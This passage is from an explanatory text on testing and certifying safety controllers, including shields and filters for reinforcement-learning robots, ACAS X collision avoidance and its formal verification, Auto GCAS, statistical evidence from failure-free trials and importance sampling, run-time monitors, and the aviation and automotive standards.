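| Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

S2C performed best, but with three violations in 20 rounds, it does not guarantee safety. With so few rounds, its true violation rate could be from 3 to 38 per cent, which overlaps with the range for the next-best method. The simulations are stronger evidence. Over 31,200 games of the same type, S2C stayed safe in 88 per cent and the next-best method in 70 per cent. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the filter intervened on the real robot.

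Their simulations also show that adding a filter after training can make a policy perform worse. When they added one to the policy trained on episodes that ended at a violation, its win rate in the attack-and-defence game fell from 68 to 46 per cent, and it became no safer. The policy kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct, because it had been trained without one.

In tests by So and colleagues, the same model of robot used their effort-based filter while a small drone flew around it and kept turning towards it at random. The robot had to pass four waypoints within 30 seconds, and its filter had trained only with drones that fly straight. The effort-based filter had the best safety rate and made the most progress of the filters they compared, and the filter with a fixed disturbance limit came second. In one run, a filter that had trained without disturbances let the robot collide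 with the drone when the drone turned into its path.

Some filters enforce the task as well as safety. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot with an ordinary walking policy has to cross a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, a filter that only prevented failures rarely let the robot cross, and one that also required it to reach the far side often let it fall on landing. With a third filter, which required it to cross, land and then stay safe, the robot succeeded significantly more often over 1,000 simulated episodes. The real robot also made the jump with this filter.

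## Testing and certifying the finished controller

Before a controller goes into an aircraft or a car, an assessor who did not build it has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. That evidence is usually a mixture of proofs, simulations and field tests. The order in which the assessor reads it matters, because an impressive test record can distract from a weak model.

### What to ask for, and in what order

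Certification starts with the specification, because proofs and tests can only show that a controller meets its written requirements. In aircraft collision avoidance, the event to prevent is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision. The definition is easy to test, but its distances are based on the size of crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones, so an assessor should ask where each number in a specification came from.

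The model comes next, with a list of its assumptions and the evidence for each. A plumber can check that the tank's inlet delivers at most 2 litres a second, but checking that gusts displace a drone 5 per cent of the time takes thousands of flights.

The proof is worth reading only after that. Most importantly, it must cover the controller that will actually run. A proof about the entries in a table, for example, does not cover the program that interpolates between them. If the controller keeps learning in service, the proof has to hold for every policy it might learn, as a shield's proof does.

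Test results come last, and the most useful tests check the proof's assumptions, such as those about the sensors, the timing and the model's limits.

### Measures for comparing controllers

Five measures make most of the methods comparable, though each can mislead:

| Measure | How to count it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in training | Per hour, from the first step | Dangers that the training environment lacks |
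| Violations in use | Per hour, with the final settings | Rare failures, if the test is short |
| Interventions | Share of the learner's actions that the shield changes | Whether the learner or the shield is at fault |
| Performance | Compared with the best safe policy | Over-caution in the model itself |
| Broken assumptions | Violations and time to detection after a deliberate fault | Faults that nobody thought of |

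An assessor may learn very little from zero violations in a simulator. If the simulator and the shield use the same model, the shield's safety theorem already rules out violations, and ten million clean runs only test the software for bugs. The result is stronger evidence if a separate team wrote the simulator from its own measurements.

A formal check of a trained agent can have a similar weakness. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues trained their grid-world agent for 2,000 episodes, then used its behaviour over the next 100 to build a Markov chain, a model with fixed transition probabilities and no choices. A model checker can calculate exactly how likely this chain is to reach the goal within 100 steps. But the chain is only an estimate of the agent's behaviour, and its states record the agent's position but not the adversary's. A kind of collision that happens in 2 per cent of episodes also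 has a 13 per cent chance of never happening in the 100 episodes used to build the chain.

A low intervention rate can mean that the learner behaves well or that the shield misses dangers. To tell the two apart, a tester can replay the blocked actions in an independent simulator and count how many would have caused harm. In aviation, the main measure of this kind is how often alerts occur in encounters that were never dangerous, according to Katz and colleagues.

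How good a controller's performance looks depends on what it is compared with. On the trip to Sydney, the learner restricted to safe choices looks slow compared with the unrestricted learner, but fast compared with picking safe choices at random. The best safe policy would be the fairest comparison, but a program can compute it only for fairly small models. Even a controller that matches that policy can be too cautious if the model is as coarse as the tank's five-litre bands.

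Deliberately breaking an assumption can show which of two controllers proven to meet the same original specification has a larger safety margin. When the tank's inflow is raised to 3 litres a second, a controller that opens the valve at 93 litres may flood the floor, but one that opens it only below 80 litres and closes it again after three seconds keeps the tank below 89 litres.

### How many failure-free trials it takes

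Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough successful trials to bring this chance down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 1 per cent, this gives 299 trials. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. Katz and colleagues put the world's jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, so even if every jet carried the controller, the test would take about 40 years. One failure along the way would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant change to the software would restart the count.

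Simulators are faster, but an event with a probability of one in a billion still takes billions of simulated encounters to measure directly. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by making rare events more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Suppose a drone crashes only if gusts hit it on five consecutive moves, each with probability 0.05. The probability of a crash is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. If the simulator raises the gust probability to 0.5, one run in 32 crashes. The program then gives each crash a weight of (0.05/0.5)⁵, or 0.00001, and the average over all runs estimates the original probability. A thousand runs contain about 31 crashes, enough for a rough estimate.

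The correction depends on the assumption that gusts occur on 5 per cent of moves. If they occur on 10 per cent, crashes are 32 times as likely as estimated, and adding more runs does not fix the error. Any claim of a very low failure rate, whether from simulation or proof, therefore depends partly on an argument that the model is accurate.

### Detecting that the real environment has left the model

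A run-time monitor should keep checking the model while the controller is in service. For an absolute shield, this takes one comparison per step. The monitor stores the last state and action, reads the new observation, and checks whether the model allows that transition. If the tank drops from 60 litres to 55 in one second, which the model does not allow, the monitor triggers a fallback.

Some unexpected events don't invalidate the proof. If a pipe leaks 0.3 litres a second while users draw 0.5, the level falls by 0.8 litres a second. The monitor raises no alarm, and none is needed, because the proof covers any fall of up to 1 litre a second, whatever its cause.

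The monitor can react only after the first impossible step. If a pipe bursts when the tank holds 60 litres, there is still time to respond, but a tank that held 4 litres is dry by then. A designer who wants the tank to survive the first second of a burst has to keep more water in reserve than the proof requires.

The monitor can miss a broken gauge. Whether the valve is open or closed, the model allows the level to stay the same for a second, so a gauge stuck at 50 litres never contradicts it. The controller could then overfill the tank without setting off an alarm. A second gauge would reveal the fault unless both gauges failed in the same way.

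Probabilities and liveness assumptions are harder to monitor because no single step can prove them false. The designer needs a statistical test or a deadline, and has to accept some false alarms or delay.

The fallback needs its own safety argument. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a predefined action, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region. Braking helps when a car can no longer detect what is ahead, but stopping in a motorway lane creates another danger. The assessor should check which states the fallback works in and whether it depends on the assumption whose failure triggered it.

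### ACAS X: optimised first, then checked

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led the development of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots in the last minute before a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It is intended to replace TCAS, which large airliners must carry and which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Katz and colleagues report estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and respond. But as air traffic grew, TCAS produced many unnecessary alerts.

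The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP. For vertical advice, the state consists of the aircraft's difference in altitude, their vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time until they are too close horizontally. The other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot responds to advice after a random delay. A collision carries a large penalty, and giving, strengthening or reversing advice carries a smaller one. A program works backwards from the moment of closest approach and stores the expected result of each piece of advice in a table. In flight, the system uses the table to choose the advice with the best expected result, averaged over the positions and speeds that fit its sensor data.

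Because the model uses probabilities, the system can wait before giving advice. If an intruder is still some distance away at almost the same altitude, the best choice may be to give no advice yet, since a few more seconds will show whether it will pass above or below. A controller designed for the worst case would have to act earlier.

Testing started with simulation. Analysts built models of typical encounters from nine months of US radar data, and the designers spent 15 months adjusting and retesting the system. They also used *adaptive stress testing*, in which a reinforcement learner looks for the most likely ways the system could fail. Pilots then flew 279 scripted encounters to find problems and check the simulators. Even if all of these had gone perfectly, they would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 1 per cent. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary flights led to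 further corrections.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table in a different way. For each piece of advice, they wrote a formula for its *safe region*, the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near mid-air collision. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover, then compared them with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming a three-second reaction time, they found about 15.2 billion points (2.3 per cent) where the table's advice could lead to a near mid-air collision although other advice was provably safe.

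In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. An intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate, and they will meet horizontally in about 22 seconds. If neither changes course, they pass each other's altitude after 12 seconds and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they meet. But the table's advice is "do not climb". Assuming the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, the intruder descends about 1,110 feet, and they meet with only about 67 feet between them. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to the table's estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then began improving.

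The 2.3 per cent is a share of grid points, many of which describe situations that hardly ever occur, so it is not the share of encounters that go wrong. The other 97.7 per cent are not all safe, because they include points where no advice could be proved safe. The check also assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever, while ACAS X can change it every second. When the team later allowed for one change of advice, fewer than 900 million counterexamples remained.

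The safe regions depend on the strong assumptions that the intruder flies in a straight line, the sensors are perfect and the pilot complies. The last assumption failed in 2002, when two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the system's advice.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game. They proved that, under certain conditions, the protected aircraft has a winning strategy even if the intruder manoeuvres. The proof needs a limit on the intruder's vertical acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft. As with the limit on the front car's braking, the guarantee holds only if the intruder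 stays within this limit.

Jeannin and colleagues also proposed using the safe regions in flight to check the table's advice and replace it if necessary, as a post-shield would. This requires a formula that an onboard computer can evaluate quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that the ACAS X proof uses two versions of each region. One refers to every future moment, which makes it easier to prove but slow to check. The other splits the space into cases and needs only arithmetic. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort at hundreds of hours and presents a method that derives the arithmetic version automatically.

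### Fewer alerts, and a gap near the ground

According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, FAA studies found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improves safety by 20 per cent over TCAS and gives 65 per cent fewer alerts. No airline had an operational ACAS Xa system when the agency published its report in 2026, so neither figure comes from airline service. Most of the expected benefit is in fewer alerts, which also matters for safety because pilots who receive many unnecessary warnings may stop trusting them.

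Suppressing alerts can also leave people unprotected. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The airliner's TCAS announced nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but gave no instruction to climb or descend. This was by design, because TCAS blocks such instructions on a descending aircraft below 900 feet, and the airliner was at about 450 feet.

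The NTSB explains that the designers set this limit because aircraft waiting on the runway used to trigger needless instructions in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which largely removes the reason for the limit, but nobody lowered it.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) estimates that a system using the position broadcasts of other aircraft could have given a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. ACAS X uses these broadcasts but has altitude limits, and the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether it would be safe to lower them. The investigation found many other causes, including the design of the helicopter routes, so a better warning system is only part of the remedy.

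### Taking control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls up a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, instead of advising the pilot to do so. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Under the design rules that Air Combat Command describes, the system should activate only when the jet would otherwise hit the ground. The pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

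A simplified calculation shows how late the system can act. Suppose a jet dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. If the pull-up gives it a net acceleration of 4 g perpendicular to its path, it follows a circle with a radius of 200²/(4 × 9.81), or about 1,020 metres, and loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres, before levelling out. Each second of extra margin would make the system intervene 100 metres higher, so it would more often interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

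Switching at the last moment works here because the ground does not manoeuvre and the designers know how the jet responds. An intruding aircraft may turn, so a collision-avoidance system needs more room. A last-moment switch also needs an accurate calculation, which Oh and colleagues' legged robot lacked when its filter relied on a learned value.

Auto GCAS has a good record. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's own page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. The number of pilots saved has already passed that forecast.

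Calling a recovery a "save" requires judging what would have happened without the software, and some of these judgements are more certain than others. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart. The software recovered both aircraft, and it is hard to see what else could have. A pilot who was only distracted might have pulled up in time without the software.

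The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but the saves alone are not enough to confirm this. Even 12 successes in 12 emergencies would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above 78 per cent. To judge whether the system is too cautious, an assessor would also need the number of unnecessary pull-ups per flight hour, which these accounts do not give.

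### What regulators accept

ACAS X shows that aviation regulators will accept a controller that a program optimised. Katz and colleagues describe the approval process. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and unions for pilots and air traffic controllers first agree on a performance standard, which for ACAS X includes the logic as program code. Other groups often evaluate the system independently. Regulators then issue instructions for manufacturers and approve each installation. They also set procedures and training for pilots and air traffic controllers. The table is fixed at approval, so testers can examine the same version that aircraft will use.

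Even so, adoption is slow. The ACAS Xa standard was ready in 2018, but European rules did not recognise it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify there. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022 but still allows production of existing ones. In January 2026, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing aircraft that must carry TCAS.

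The route to certification is less settled for components that learn by trial and error. ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in aircraft, suits shields and the Simplex arrangement because most of the safety argument then concerns the monitor and the backup. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning models that stop learning before approval, but it left reinforcement learning for later.

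For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a camera works correctly but misclassifies an unusual object. UL 4600 calls for the developer of an automated vehicle to provide a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components. None of these standards requires a shield or a synthesised controller. A developer can use a proof as evidence, but still has to justify the model it is based on.
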